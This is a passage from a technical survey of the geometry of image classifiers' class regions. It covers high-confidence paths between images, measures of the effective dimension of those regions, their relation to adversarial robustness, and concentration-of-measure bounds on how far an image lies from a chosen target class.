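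### Paths at high confidence

The paths described so far only had to keep the right label. A path that also keeps confidence high is harder to find, because raising the confidence threshold can split one connected region into several. This matters for Fort's claim, which is about high-confidence regions.

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for paths along which the cross-entropy loss stays below 0.001, which corresponds to a probability above 0.999. They started with two validation images that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classified with even lower loss. They found the point with the highest loss on the straight line between the images and adjusted it to lower the loss, moving it only at right angles to the line and penalising large changes. In their main example, the loss stayed below 0.001 along the path through this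 one new point. The change to the image was barely visible, with a maximum of 1% to 5% of the largest pixel value.

Connecting a photograph to an adversarial example took more work. Vrabel and colleagues altered a picture of a revolver until the network classified it as a golf ball, then looked for a path to a photograph of a real golf ball. A path with one bend still had several points with high loss, so they had to repeat the procedure on each part of it. They also connected two synthetic images optimised from noise, one of which had no recognisable content.

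They then compared 5,000 pairs of real images with 5,000 pairs of a real image and an adversarial one, but only along straight lines. For real pairs, the highest loss along the line had a median of 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of about 17%. For adversarial pairs, the median was 5.99, or about 0.25%. Some of this loss was already present at the endpoints. Relative to the worse endpoint, the probability typically fell by a little over a third between real images and by a factor of 200 on the way to an adversarial image. The evidence that an indirect path can avoid these drops and keep confidence high comes from far fewer examples.

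Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, tested high-confidence regions on a larger scale, by moving through a region instead of trying to join two given points. They started at a photograph of one class, such as a goose, and moved step by step towards a photograph of another, such as a terrier. At each step they removed the part of the movement that would change the confidence in "goose" and added a small correction to keep it high. The final image looked like the terrier, but the network still confidently labelled it "goose".

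They did this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. For an ordinary ResNet50, the root-mean-square difference between the final pictures and their targets was only about 2/255 per value. More surprisingly, confidence was also high along the straight line back to the starting photograph, even though the walk need not have been straight.

| Network | Confidence at the starting photograph | Average on the straight lines | Average over triangles |
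|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Each triangle has the starting photograph and two of the final pictures as its corners. In the ordinary ResNet50, about half of the points in the triangles had nearly the same confidence as the photograph, and most of the rest had much less. The high-confidence region therefore seems to have long arms extending from each photograph towards pictures of other classes, with gaps between them.

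Balasubramanian and colleagues also made ordinary targeted adversarial examples and drew straight lines from them to real photographs of the target class. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence fell almost to zero partway along. So if the network confidently classifies two terrier-like images as a goose, a straight high-confidence line can connect one of them to a given goose photograph but not the other. Both images could still be in the same component, since a path with bends might connect them, as it did for the revolver.

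The walking method shows that high-confidence regions are very extensive, but it can't show whether regions of the same class are connected, because every point it reaches is connected to its starting point by construction. The better test is to choose two endpoints first and then look for a high-confidence path between them, as Vrabel and colleagues did. Nguyen and colleagues also did this with two different handwritten fives, using a network narrow enough for their theorem to apply. Their path went through a four that an attack had altered so that the network classified it as a five, and confidence stayed high at all the points they checked. Nobody appears to have run this kind of search on thousands of pairs.

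### A conjecture about untrained networks

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that connections are mostly a result of high dimension and would exist without any training. In an untrained ResNet18, they found two synthetic inputs with very low loss for the same class and joined them by a path of four straight segments along which the loss stayed below 0.001. They conjecture that in a randomly initialised network almost any two inputs with similar outputs are connected, and that the probability of an exception falls exponentially as the input dimension grows.

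Their argument uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells of a grid link up into one huge cluster. They divide the input space into cells so small that the output hardly changes within each one, and treat a cell as filled if its output is in the desired range. On a flat grid, about 59% of the cells must be filled before a huge cluster appears. In high dimensions each cell has so many neighbours that a tiny fraction is enough. If each cell has a probability p of being filled, their approximation for the share of filled cells outside the huge cluster is

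share cut off ≈ e^(−pD)

With p = 0.01 and D = 3,072, this is less than 1 in 10^13.

The weak point is the assumption that neighbouring cells are independent, which Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They expect the true connectivity to be even better because neighbouring cells tend to have similar outputs, but this similarity doesn't guarantee connected regions. In the made-up classifier with 10^481 cat regions, almost every small cell has the same label as its neighbours, and the regions are still separate. A proof would have to show that random networks don't produce such patterns. The untrained loops in the study by Swaminathan and Akgün offer some support for the conjecture, since the search first had to find paths for all four sides of each loop. However, those paths kept the label but not the confidence.

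### Words and pictures on a slice

Fort's most striking illustration seems to show separate regions directly. Fort started with a CIFAR-10 picture of a biplane, X_0, and looked for two perturbations, P_x and P_y, which define a plane through the input space:

X_0 + αP_x + βP_y

Each pair of whole numbers α and β gives one point on a grid. Fort assigned a target label to each of 288 grid points and optimised both perturbations together, with the same loss as in a multi-attack. On the resulting plane, the points that ResNet50 labels "laptop" spell "AGI", the points labelled "turtle" form the outline of a tortoise, and the background points are labelled "daisy".

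Skorokhodov and Burtsev, whom Fort cites, had already done something similar with a network's weights. They found planes in weight space on which the training loss traces shapes such as a bat, a skull and the planet Saturn. Fort attributes the pictures in input space to the huge number of regions that surround an image.

The letters A, G and I are three separate patches of "laptop" on the plane, but they may join outside it. A flat cut through the fingers of a glove shows several ovals, although the glove is in one piece. A closed outline on a slice doesn't prove that the region has a hole, because a level cut through a bowl gives a ring although the bowl has no hole. The picture shows how freely an attacker can arrange labels on a plane, but it would look the same if ResNet50 had exactly one region for each class.

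Fort doesn't report whether the letters join outside the plane. One could easily run the path search of Fawzi and colleagues from a point in the A to a point in the I, and their results suggest it would find a path with a small detour. Requiring high confidence along the whole path would test Fort's description more closely.

The regions that Fort calls distinct are probably connected in the input space as a whole. They could still be disconnected near the image, meaning that any path between them has to leave a small ball around it. None of the path studies tested this, because none restricted its paths to such a ball. The paths they found were nearly straight, which hints that many connections are local, since a straight line between two points in a ball stays inside it. But those paths joined images that were far apart, so a detour of 1.1 was tiny by comparison. If two adversarial examples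 near the same photograph also needed a detour of 1.1, the path would leave a ball of radius 0.5.

A direct test would run many targeted attacks on one photograph from different random starting points, all with the same target label and size limit. The path search would then try to connect the results without exceeding that limit. If it nearly always succeeded, the photograph would have about one region per class nearby, and little evidence would remain for an astronomical number of distinct regions. Frequent failures would be harder to interpret, because the search might have missed a path.

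## The effective dimension of high-confidence regions

A path between two images can be very narrow, so the path searches don't show how much of the surrounding space has the same label. Researchers describe this with an effective dimension, the number of directions in which a region extends appreciably.

Every non-empty high-confidence region has an ordinary dimension of 3,072, so ordinary dimension is no use for comparing them. A network's output changes continuously, so if it gives an image a probability of 0.95 for "cat", it also gives more than 0.9 to every image close enough to that one, in all 3,072 directions. The region therefore contains a small ball of full dimension. A sheet of paper is also three-dimensional, though most people would say it has two dimensions because it is so thin. An effective dimension needs a rule for when a region is too thin in a direction for that direction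 to count, and the three measures in use have different rules.

### Random slices

In three-dimensional space, a randomly placed line nearly always meets a given plane but nearly always misses another line. More generally, two random flat subspaces of dimensions a and b in a D-dimensional space meet if a + b is at least D, and otherwise usually miss. If random d-dimensional slices reliably meet an unknown flat set and smaller slices don't, the set must have D − d dimensions.

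Fort and colleagues apply this to the regions of a classifier. They start at a training image of another class, choose d random perpendicular directions, and use an optimiser to search the slice they span through that image for the input with the highest probability of the target class. They do this ten times for each d and fit an S-shaped curve to the best probabilities. d* is the value of d at which the curve passes 50%, and the effective dimension is 3,072 − d*. A probability above 50% guarantees that the classifier picks the target class, but it is a lower threshold than the 90% that Salvatore and colleagues use.

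For a ResNet20 with over 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, d* was below 72 for every class, so all ten regions had effective dimensions above 3,000. A second copy, trained from different random weights, gave consistent results. The dimensions were also very high for a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

### Gaussian width

A real region is neither flat nor infinite, so counting its dimensions needs justification. Fort and colleagues justify this with a theorem that Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988.

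Imagine a sphere of radius 1 around the starting image, and move every point of the region straight towards or away from the image until it lies on this sphere. The result is a patch S. A slice through the starting image meets the region exactly when it meets S, so only the size of S matters. Its Gaussian width is

w(S) = average over g of [largest value of g · x for x in S]

where g is a list of D independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. For each g, the bracket says how far S extends in that direction. A solid ball of radius 1 and dimension d has a width of about √d, so w² behaves like a count of dimensions, and Fort and colleagues use w(S)² as the effective dimension.

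Gordon's theorem implies that a random d-dimensional slice almost certainly misses S if D − d is well above w(S)². Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, point out that the converse, a hit when D − d is well below w(S)², is guaranteed only for sets that are convex on the sphere, and class regions are not. This hardly affects the measurement, because reliable hits imply a large width whatever the region's shape. However, the theorem's constants are loose. If 90% of 72-dimensional slices hit a region, the theorem guarantees only that w² is at least about 2,480. The figure of 3,000 assumes that the threshold lies exactly where D − d equals w².

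### The same ball from two distances

Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) prove in *Living on the edge* that the threshold is sharp for convex cones. In their example, a circular cone in 128 dimensions whose sides make an angle of 30 degrees with its axis has an effective dimension of about 32.5, close to a quarter of 128. For a circular cone with angle α in D dimensions, the effective dimension is about D sin² α.

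A ball seen from outside fills a cone of this kind. If its radius is r and its centre is a distance R away, sin α is r/R, so

effective dimension ≈ D × (r/R)²

In 3,072 dimensions, the same solid ball scores 768 when its centre is two radii from the starting image and 192 when it is four radii away. To score 3,000, the ball needs a radius that is 98.8% of the distance from the starting image to its centre, which puts the image almost on the ball's surface.

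Larsen and colleagues found this dependence on the starting point in experiments on a network's weights rather than its input images. They searched random slices of weight space for weights that classify well. When they first trained the network normally for a few steps, which brought the starting point closer to good weights, slices of fewer dimensions were enough to reach the same high accuracy.

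A high score on this test therefore means the region looks enormous from the starting image. It could be very large, very close, or fairly large and fairly close.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, give a reason to think that closeness does much of the work. They ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs but let the attacker move only within a random subspace of d dimensions. For an L2 limit ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on the single quantity ε√(d/D). A flat boundary would give exactly this result. A random slice captures a share d/D of the squared length of the gradient, so if the boundary is a distance t away in the full space, the shortest route to it within the slice has length

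t × √(D/d)

If a flat boundary is a distance t away in the full 3,072-dimensional space, it is typically about 6.5t away within a random 72-dimensional slice. The slice always reaches the boundary, but the distance grows as the slice's dimension shrinks.

This suggests a simple reading of d*. Suppose the boundary of the target region is roughly flat, but only out to a distance L from the image. A slice then reaches the region when t√(D/d) is less than L, which gives

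d* ≈ D × (t/L)²

A d* of 72 requires only that the region extend to 6.5 times the distance of its nearest point. Like the half-space model, this calculation is an illustration, and nobody has measured L. It does separate two properties that the effective dimension combines.

Some of the points where the slices find their targets may lie outside the cube of valid images. Fort and colleagues describe no step that keeps the search inside the cube, and Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks are confident in almost every direction far outside it.

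### Participation ratio

Salvatore and colleagues measure dimension from samples instead of slices. They start from an image with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and change it by gradient ascent, clipping the values to that range after each step, until the network gives the target class a probability above 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times per class to get a cloud of points inside the region.

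The participation ratio describes the shape of this cloud. Its principal axes are perpendicular directions along which the samples vary independently in the statistical sense of being uncorrelated, and λ_j is the variance along axis j. Then

participation ratio = (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_D²)

Three equal variances give a participation ratio of 3. Variances of 1, 1 and 0.01 give 2.02, so the thin direction adds almost nothing. Even thousands of thin directions can add little. A cloud in 3,072 dimensions with a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along each of the others has a participation ratio of 1.7.

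The participation ratio does not depend on the size of the cloud, because doubling the cloud's width in every direction multiplies every variance by four, and that factor cancels. A tiny ball therefore has the same participation ratio as one that fills the cube.

The participation ratio also doesn't reflect local structure. A long thread wound evenly through a box has a participation ratio of 3, the same as the box, even though the thread is locally one-dimensional.

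### The two nearest neighbours

The other measure that Salvatore and colleagues use is meant to see the thread as one-dimensional. For each sample, they find the distances r_1 and r_2 to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours among the other samples. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface,

share of samples with r_2/r_1 greater than m = m^(−d)

The median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for a flat sheet (d = 2), 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0014 for d = 500. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives d.

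*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) introduced this estimator and tested it on curved and unevenly sampled sets of up to 20 dimensions. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension d, so in hundreds of dimensions there are too few samples and the estimate is too low. Salvatore and colleagues found that their estimates were still rising at a million samples, roughly with the logarithm of the sample size, so they report them as lower bounds.

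### Networks and natural images

Both measures also apply to ordinary photographs, which Salvatore and colleagues use as a stand-in for what people would recognise as a class.

| Images in the sample | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Region of a standard WideResNet | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
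| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Regions of the most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
| Region of a standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |
| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP, descriptions of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

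CLIP is a network that learned to match pictures with text. It has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues define its region for a text as all images whose similarity score with that text is at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 against vague descriptions such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Photographs of cats are therefore probably outside CLIP's "cat" region, which makes the comparison with photographs less direct than it looks. The region for a string of random letters had the same measured dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", so the measured dimension in CLIP has little to do with the concept.

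Other methods also give low dimensions for photographs. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used the distances to between 3 and 20 neighbours to estimate 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. They checked the method on dog pictures from an image generator with only ten inputs free to vary, and the estimates settled around 10. In their preliminary tests, the two-nearest-neighbour estimator gave unreasonable values for some natural and synthetic images, so the figures of 20 and 45 are less certain than the general conclusion that photographs have few dimensions.

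One published number doesn't fit. Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of 260 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, against about 10 from Salvatore and colleagues. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match natural images on this measure. But Fort and colleagues also report that 98 principal axes hold 90% of the variance. Even if those 98 variances were all equal, the participation ratio could be no higher than

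1 / (0.9² / 98) ≈ 121

so 260 can't be the same quantity. They may have used standard deviations in the formula where Salvatore and colleagues use variances, which would give a larger number. The value of 10 is consistent with the other figures.

### An ellipsoid in a cube

Salvatore and colleagues argue from these measurements that a standard network's region for "cat" fills so much of the input space that every image is close to it, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. They call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. To connect dimension with distance, they use a toy case where the region is a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid inside a D-dimensional space.

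Let the image and the centre of the ellipsoid be two random points of the cube. Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference between the two points has variance 1/6. We can split this difference into two perpendicular parts.

The ellipsoid has no thickness in the D − d directions perpendicular to it, so the image has to cross the whole gap in those directions. The expected squared length of that gap is (D − d)/6.

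The part parallel to the ellipsoid covers d directions and has a length close to √(d/6). Here the image only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface. If a sphere with the same root-mean-square radius R replaces the ellipsoid, the remaining gap is √(d/6) − R, or zero if that is negative. Adding the squares gives

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²

Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii evenly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. They chose this range to give the full-dimensional ellipsoid roughly the volume they estimate for a standard network's region. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6 = 508.7. The second is zero because √(20/6) is about 1.8, which is less than R, so the total is about 509. With d = 3,060, the first term is 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, so the total is about 13.

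Their simulation agrees at the low end, giving about 500, but gives about 50 at the high end. The difference comes from approximating the ellipsoid as a sphere. A typical image is outside the ellipsoid mainly because of the short axes, which the root-mean-square radius doesn't adequately reflect. Solving for the nearest point on the actual ellipsoid gives about 53 for d = 3,060, close to the simulated value.

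For comparison, the expected squared distance between two random points of the cube is 512, which corresponds to a distance of about 22.6. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid is therefore hardly nearer than a random point, while one with 3,060 dimensions is about a third as far away, at 7.3. That is still about four times the L2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255, which is 1.7. In the toy model, then, a high-dimensional region is closer but still out of reach of a standard attack.

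More importantly, the result depends on the radii as much as on the dimension. If all 3,060 radii were 1, the formula would give

2 + (22.6 − 1)² ≈ 468

which is nearly as far away as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. A region has to be both high-dimensional and large to be close to most images, and the participation ratio contains no information about size.

### Samples that start as noise

A harder problem for the argument is that every sample starts as uniform noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If the target region comes very close to every noise image, each search ends after a tiny step and the samples are almost the same as the noise they started from. Their participation ratio would then be close to 3,072, even if the region were a thread that wound past every starting point.

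One can check how near the samples are to plain noise. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a limited number of samples lowers the participation ratio in a predictable way. When every pixel value is available, their law reduces to

1 / (measured ratio) ≈ 1 / (number of samples) + 1 / (true ratio)

For a million images of pure noise, this predicts about 3,063 at 3,072 dimensions and 130,800 at 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and over 130,000 for the standard ResNet-50. (The figure of over 135,000 for CLIP is slightly more than a million independent samples should give, and would need about 1.3 million.)

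Noise images give nearest-neighbour estimates close to the published lower bounds. The squared distances from one noise image to a million others are nearly normally distributed, with mean D/6 and variance about D/30. The two smallest are typically so close together that the estimate is about 460 for 3,072 dimensions and 3,460 for 150,528. The published lower bounds are 500 for the standard network and 3,450 for CLIP.

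So for standard networks, both measures give roughly the same values as they would for the starting noise. The useful finding is that gradient ascent turns nearly any noise image into a confident example of nearly any class with very little change. High dimension might explain why the noise is so close to these regions, as the ellipsoid suggests, but these measurements can't show that it does, because closeness alone would have produced the same values.

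Salvatore and colleagues also ran the search for the "truck" class starting from photographs, and the distances closely tracked those from noise but were slightly shorter. This answers the concern that distances measured from noise might be unusual. It doesn't help in estimating the region's dimension, because the samples still depend on their starting points. One way to remove that dependence would be to take a long random walk inside the region from each sample and then recompute the participation ratio.

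The random slices are better evidence because they start from photographs and don't depend on the spread of a set of samples. A d* below 72 shows that each class takes up a very wide angle as seen from a training image of another class. If the regions were thin threads, a 72-dimensional slice would nearly always miss them. But the slices don't separate closeness from extent, so they support the view that every class is close and opens out widely without showing which property is responsible for the other.

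### Eighteen networks of varying robustness

If the argument is right, networks with lower-dimensional regions should be harder to attack. Salvatore and colleagues tested this by sampling the regions of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all with some adversarial robustness, and plotting the average dimension against robust accuracy. Both measures of dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. The squared distance from noise to the region increased, from almost zero for the standard network to about 600 for the networks with the lowest-dimensional regions. They found the same trend on ImageNet, using nine classes and a threshold of 0.8.

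Low participation ratios are more informative than high ones, because starting from noise does not help produce them. A participation ratio of 250 means that searches from a million unrelated noise images ended up in similar places. For the most robust networks, some of the resulting samples even resemble their target class. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the samples for horse, dog and deer are recognisable, and these classes have the network's lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140. Almost all the other samples look like noise.

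The match with photographs is weak in other respects. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the samples with those in photographs. The overlap was no better than chance for standard networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. Photographs have much more power in coarse patterns than in fine ones, while samples from a standard network have about the same power at every scale. Samples from robust networks are closer to photographs in this respect but still don't match them.

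There are two reasons to be careful about the trend itself.

- **Much of the gain in robustness comes before the dimension falls far.** A network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog figure is barely below the 3,060 of a network with no robust accuracy at all. If robustness required a low dimension, 43% should have been out of reach with regions like these.
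- **The threshold of 0.9 is stricter for robust networks.** They are less confident even on ordinary test images. Multiplying a robust network's logits by 3 would enlarge its high-confidence regions and bring them closer to noise, but its robust accuracy would stay exactly the same.

Setting the threshold separately for each network, for example at its median confidence on test images, would remove the second problem. The trend may well remain, because the differences in dimension are large, but some of it probably comes from the scale of the logits.

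### Robustness to corruption and robustness to attack

Fort and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion four years earlier. They trained WideResNets of 11 different widths, each from 15 random starting points, and tested them on images with added Gaussian noise and on a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption. Networks whose regions had higher effective dimensions were more robust to both.

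Most other ways of improving a network also raised the dimension. Wider networks had higher-dimensional regions, as did networks trained on more data. The training sets ranged from 250 images to the full 50,000, and every network was trained until it fitted its training set perfectly. Fort and colleagues suggest that more training points might connect regions that had been separate. During a single training run, the dimension dropped early and then rose towards the end.

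Both findings can be true because a network can become much better at handling noise and still fail under attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a length of about 2.8 in 3,072 dimensions, but it moves an image only about 0.05 towards any particular flat boundary. If that boundary is 0.2 away, the noise will almost never cross it, while an attacker with an L2 limit of 0.5 will cross it easily.

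The two studies also compared different kinds of networks. Fort and colleagues used no adversarial training, so their networks probably all had a robust accuracy near zero. They found a correlation among ordinary networks that vary in how well they perform their task. Salvatore and colleagues compared networks that differ mainly in their adversarial training. Their participation ratio would also poorly distinguish ordinary networks from one another, because it is close to its maximum for all of them.

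Nobody seems to have run the slice method on adversarially trained networks, which would be the obvious way to settle this. By the formula d* ≈ D(t/L)², if adversarial training tripled the distance t to the nearest boundary and left L unchanged, a d* of 72 would rise to 648, and the effective dimension would fall from 3,000 to 2,424. The slice results would then be consistent with those of Salvatore and colleagues. Among ordinary networks, the dimension could still rise with better training if L grew faster than t.

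### Random labels and ensembles

The other conflict is that networks with lower-dimensional regions are not always harder to multi-attack. Fort and colleagues found that training on randomly shuffled labels raises d*, which means the regions have a lower dimension. Combining several networks into an ensemble also lowers the dimension. Fort later found that multi-attacks were harder against ensembles but easier against networks trained on random labels.

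For small ensembles, d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of members. Fort and colleagues explain this with the earlier rule for flat subspaces. If each member's region is missing 50 dimensions, and the regions point in unrelated directions, then the places where four members agree are missing 200. The explanation is a little too strong, because two fully confident members out of four are enough for an average probability of 50%, even if the other two disagree. This may be part of why the rule works well only for small ensembles.

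Treating distance and extent separately can explain the conflict. Random labels probably interleave the regions more finely, which would reduce both the distance from each image to a boundary (t) and the extent of each region (L). If t halves and L drops to a quarter, d* rises from 72 to 288 and the effective dimension falls. A multi-attack still benefits from the smaller t because it can use all 3,072 dimensions and move directly toward the nearest boundary.

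Fort and colleagues show a two-dimensional slice on which single networks have long, thin high-probability areas that vanish after ensemble averaging. Without these areas, the nearest region of a given class should be further away, which raises t. Slices then miss the region more often, and a multi-attack becomes longer.

This explanation is untested, and the experiments it combines used different networks. Fort and colleagues measured dimension in ensembles of ResNet20s, while Fort attacked ensembles of small four-layer networks. For random labels, the dimension measurements mainly used a ResNet20 and the attacks a ResNet50. Measuring d* along with the distance to the nearest boundary and the largest successful multi-attack on the same networks would show whether the effective dimension predicts anything about multi-attacks that distance doesn't.

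## The distance from an image to a chosen class

Let d_k be the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the classifier give an image the label k. An untargeted attack only has to cover the smallest of these distances over all the wrong classes, but a targeted attack has to reach its chosen class, which may be farther away. Carlini and Wagner call it the best case for a targeted attack when the target is the nearest wrong class. In their average case the attacker draws the target at random from the wrong classes, and in their worst case the target is the class that is hardest to reach from that image.

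For the mid-grey picture in the two-pixel example, the best case is 0.15 (ship), the worst is 0.2 (dog) and the average is 0.175. The picture at (0.9, 0.5) is 0.04 from the cat region and 0.47 from the ship region, so its worst case is nearly twelve times its best. The gap between best and worst case can therefore vary widely between images, even with one classifier.

Carlini and Wagner measured these L2 distances on real networks, averaged over 1,000 images of each kind:

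| Images | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

The worst-case distance is about twice the best-case distance for digits and seven times for ImageNet. Some of that increase is expected, because choosing among 999 target classes instead of nine tends to lower the minimum distance and raise the maximum. The ImageNet results cover only 100 targets, so the true extremes are probably further apart. The attacks also date from 2016, and as *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes, the distance an attack finds is only an upper limit on the true distance.

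Even the worst case, a distance of 2.22, is tiny. The ImageNet network takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, and a perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each color value by about 1/255 of its range. A photograph is surprisingly close to even the hardest to reach of a hundred unrelated classes, and the best-known attempt to explain this is based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

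### Why most points lie near a boundary

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. In a picture of random noise with D values, the average typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.29/√D. Changing every value by that amount flips the label, and the L2 length of the change is 0.29 whatever D is. The cube of possible pictures measures 55 units between opposite corners for CIFAR-10 and 388 for 224 × 224 pictures, yet nearly all of its volume is within 1 unit of this boundary.

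Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) show in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that it doesn't depend on the boundary being flat. Their argument has four steps.

1. Take a class whose region fills at most half of the cube. The other labels then fill at least half. Call that part A.
2. Expand A by adding every point within a distance ε of it. An isoperimetric inequality, which limits how slowly a set can grow when it expands, gives

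   volume of expanded A ≥ Φ(a + √(2π) × ε)

   where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and a is the number for which Φ(a) equals the volume of A.
3. Since A fills at least half of the cube, a is at least 0. The points that are more than ε from any other label therefore fill at most exp(−πε²) / (2πε) of the cube.
4. Images of the class aren't spread evenly over the cube. Let U be the highest density they reach anywhere, where an even spread has density 1. The probability that a random image of the class is safe is then at most

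   U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

For ε = 1 and U = 1, this is 0.7%. So if no class fills more than half of the cube, then for any classifier, an image that looks like noise is within a distance of 1 of an image with a different label at least 99.3% of the time.

The dimension D doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how visible the perturbation is. A perturbation of length 1 is about 4.6/255 per value in 3,072 dimensions and 0.7/255 in 150,528.

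### From any wrong class to a chosen one

The inequality in step 2 holds for a set of any volume, so A can be the region of one target class. If that region fills a tenth of the cube, half of all points are within 0.51 of it and 99% are within 1.44. If the region is a hundred times smaller, filling a thousandth of the cube, both distances grow by only 0.72, to 1.23 and 2.16.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, turn this into a theorem about targeted attacks. (They also correct the exponent in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which has 2π where the proof gives π.) They assume that every class's region has a volume of at least V0, and show that a targeted attack needs at most this much extra length:

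extra length = √(ln(1/V0) / π)

For V0 = 1/1,000 this is 1.48. They then measure distortion by the mean squared error (MSE), the squared L2 length divided by D. If the MSE allowed for the untargeted attack stays fixed as D grows, the attack's length grows like √D, while the extra length needed to reach the chosen class stays the same. The ratio of the extra length to the untargeted length therefore approaches zero.

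That conclusion depends on what one holds fixed, and experiments usually fix the success rate instead. For noise-like images in any number of dimensions, the length that guarantees 99% success is 0.93 for a region filling half the cube and 2.16 for one filling a thousandth of it, a ratio of 2.3.

The theorem also requires V0 to be independent of D. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because m regions have an average volume of 1/m, but the smallest region could be much smaller than that. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed a million noise images to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it labelled most of them "8". They also gave a million images of structured noise to seven ImageNet networks. Depending on the network, between 539 and 999 of the 1,000 classes received no images, and two networks put all the images into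 a single class. This is a rough test because the noise was 32 × 32 and the networks were built for 224 × 224 pictures, but regions of equal size look unlikely.

Unequal regions weaken the theorem less than one might expect, because the extra length grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 1/V0. It is 2.1 for a region that fills a millionth of the cube and 8.6 for one that fills 10^−100. A volume that shrinks exponentially with dimension is a more serious problem. If V0 = exp(−aD) for some constant a, the extra length is √(aD/π), which grows as fast as the allowed length and so never becomes negligible.

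In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, searches that started from noise ended at a squared distance of about 600 from their starting points. If those searches found nearly the closest high-confidence points, the inequality implies that the high-confidence regions fill less than 10^−800 of the cube.

### Real images fill almost none of the cube

A more basic objection concerns U, the peak density of the source class. Photographs are smooth and structured, so a class of photographs occupies a minute part of the cube and its density there is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure how minute. For each class in three sets of images, they found the smallest box that held all the samples, with its sides along the principal axes, and computed

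λ = −ln(volume of the box) / D

| Image set | Average λ at 32 × 32 | Average λ at 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated images | 1.28 | 2.70 |

A λ of 0.80 in 3,072 dimensions corresponds to a box that fills about 10^−1,067 of the cube. U must be at least 1 divided by that volume, so the bound is informative only when the MSE is above roughly λ/π, or 0.25. An MSE that large means every value typically changes by half the full brightness range, which is more than the typical difference between two images of pure noise. The attacks in the experiments typically have an MSE between 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the bound holds for those images but gives no information about them.

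The exact values of λ are somewhat uncertain. A box needs more samples than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. At 96 × 96 there are 27,648 dimensions, only slightly fewer than the number of samples, so the narrowest sides of the box may be narrow partly for lack of data. This could account for some of the rise in λ with resolution, but the error would have to be huge to change the conclusion about the bound.

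Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that tiny volumes are necessary for robustness, but they aren't sufficient. They are necessary because removing a thin outer layer from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume. A ball in 3,072 dimensions, for example, keeps only about 4 × 10^−14 of its volume when its radius shrinks by 1%. The safe images of a class are the ones that remain after the layer is removed, so they have to fit into very little space. Robustness is possible if the classes occupy small sets that are also well separated from each other. Nobody has managed to check this condition for photographs, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it generally intractable.

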